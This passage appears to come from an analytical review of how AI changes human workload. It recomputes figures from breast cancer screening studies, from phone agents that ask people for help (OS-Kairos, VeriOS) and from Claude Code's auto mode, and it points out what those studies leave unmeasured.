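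Additional recalls could cancel the saving, because each one takes a radiologist about an hour. If each reading takes a minute, replacing one reader saves 100 minutes for every 100 women, and 1.7 extra recalls would use up that time. The programme recalls 3.2% of women, so on these assumptions it would lose time overall if that rate rose above about 4.9%. On the same assumptions, the 48,444 readings avoided in MASAI would take about 800 hours, while its 83 additional recalls would take about 83 hours. All but seven of those recalls correspond to additional cancers found.

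AI can also increase the workload, depending on where it enters the process. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026), using AI for an additional read found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%. In a model of the same service, having AI replace the second reader for some cases reduced the workload by 44% with one cancer missed, or by 37% with none missed.

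### Agents that ask for help with a phone or computer

Studies of agents that operate apps and websites usually report how many more tasks succeed when the agent can ask for help, but give less detail about how much help it needs. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that gives each intended action a confidence score from 1 to 5. If the score is below 4, a person supplies the next action. The researchers had GPT-4o score an existing agent's actions, then trained that agent to produce the scores along with its actions.

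The share of tasks completed on the test set rose from 14.3% to 88.2%. However, the original agent completed 55.9% without asking for help after ordinary training on the same kind of data, so 32 points is a fairer estimate of the improvement than 74. Whenever the agent asked for help in this test, it received the recorded correct action, so asking always succeeded.

Cheng and colleagues don't give the number of interventions, but their other figures imply it. Judged against GPT-4o's scores, 70.75% of the agent's requests for help were necessary, 96.44% of its decisions to go ahead alone were sound, and 86.87% of both kinds together were right. If *x* is the share of steps at which it asked,

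0.7075*x* + 0.9644(1 − *x*) = 0.8687,

so *x* is about 37%. With about five steps in a task, the agent asked about twice per task.

In a separate test of 50 phone tasks, a real person helped the agent. It completed 70% of them, compared with 26% for the original agent and 32% when GPT-4o gave the help instead of a person. Doing all 50 tasks by hand would have taken 229 steps. The agent took 265, and if it asked for help as often as before, the person supplied about 99 of them. That would be 57% fewer steps than the person would have taken by hand, or 27% fewer if we add the roughly 69 steps needed to do the 15 failed tasks by hand. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the person's time, and someone who has to wait for the agent's next question might save no time.

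In *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks the user a question instead of handing over the step. It asks when it detects a problem such as missing information, an unexpected pop-up or a sensitive action, then uses the answer to choose its next action. On a set of screenshots, it chose the right action 73.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best of 13 other agents. The gains were largest when the agent lacked information that only the user had. It was right in 73.2% of those cases, while no other agent exceeded 21.4%. On ordinary screens, it did about as well as the best of the others.

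The researchers wrote the users' answers in advance, and the published results don't include the number of questions or how long they would take to answer. About 60% of the screenshots showed a problem that called for a question, so the results don't measure how often the agent would interrupt someone in ordinary use. An agent that asked on every screen might also do well on this test, which is a good reason to report the number of questions alongside the success rate.

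Figures from products have similar gaps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. For a single session, that means 89% fewer interruptions per hour of the agent's work. This figure doesn't show how much time users save, because they may run more sessions. One engineer in the article often has three or four open at once. If each of four sessions interrupted him a ninth as often as before, he would get 44% as many interruptions as he used to get from one.
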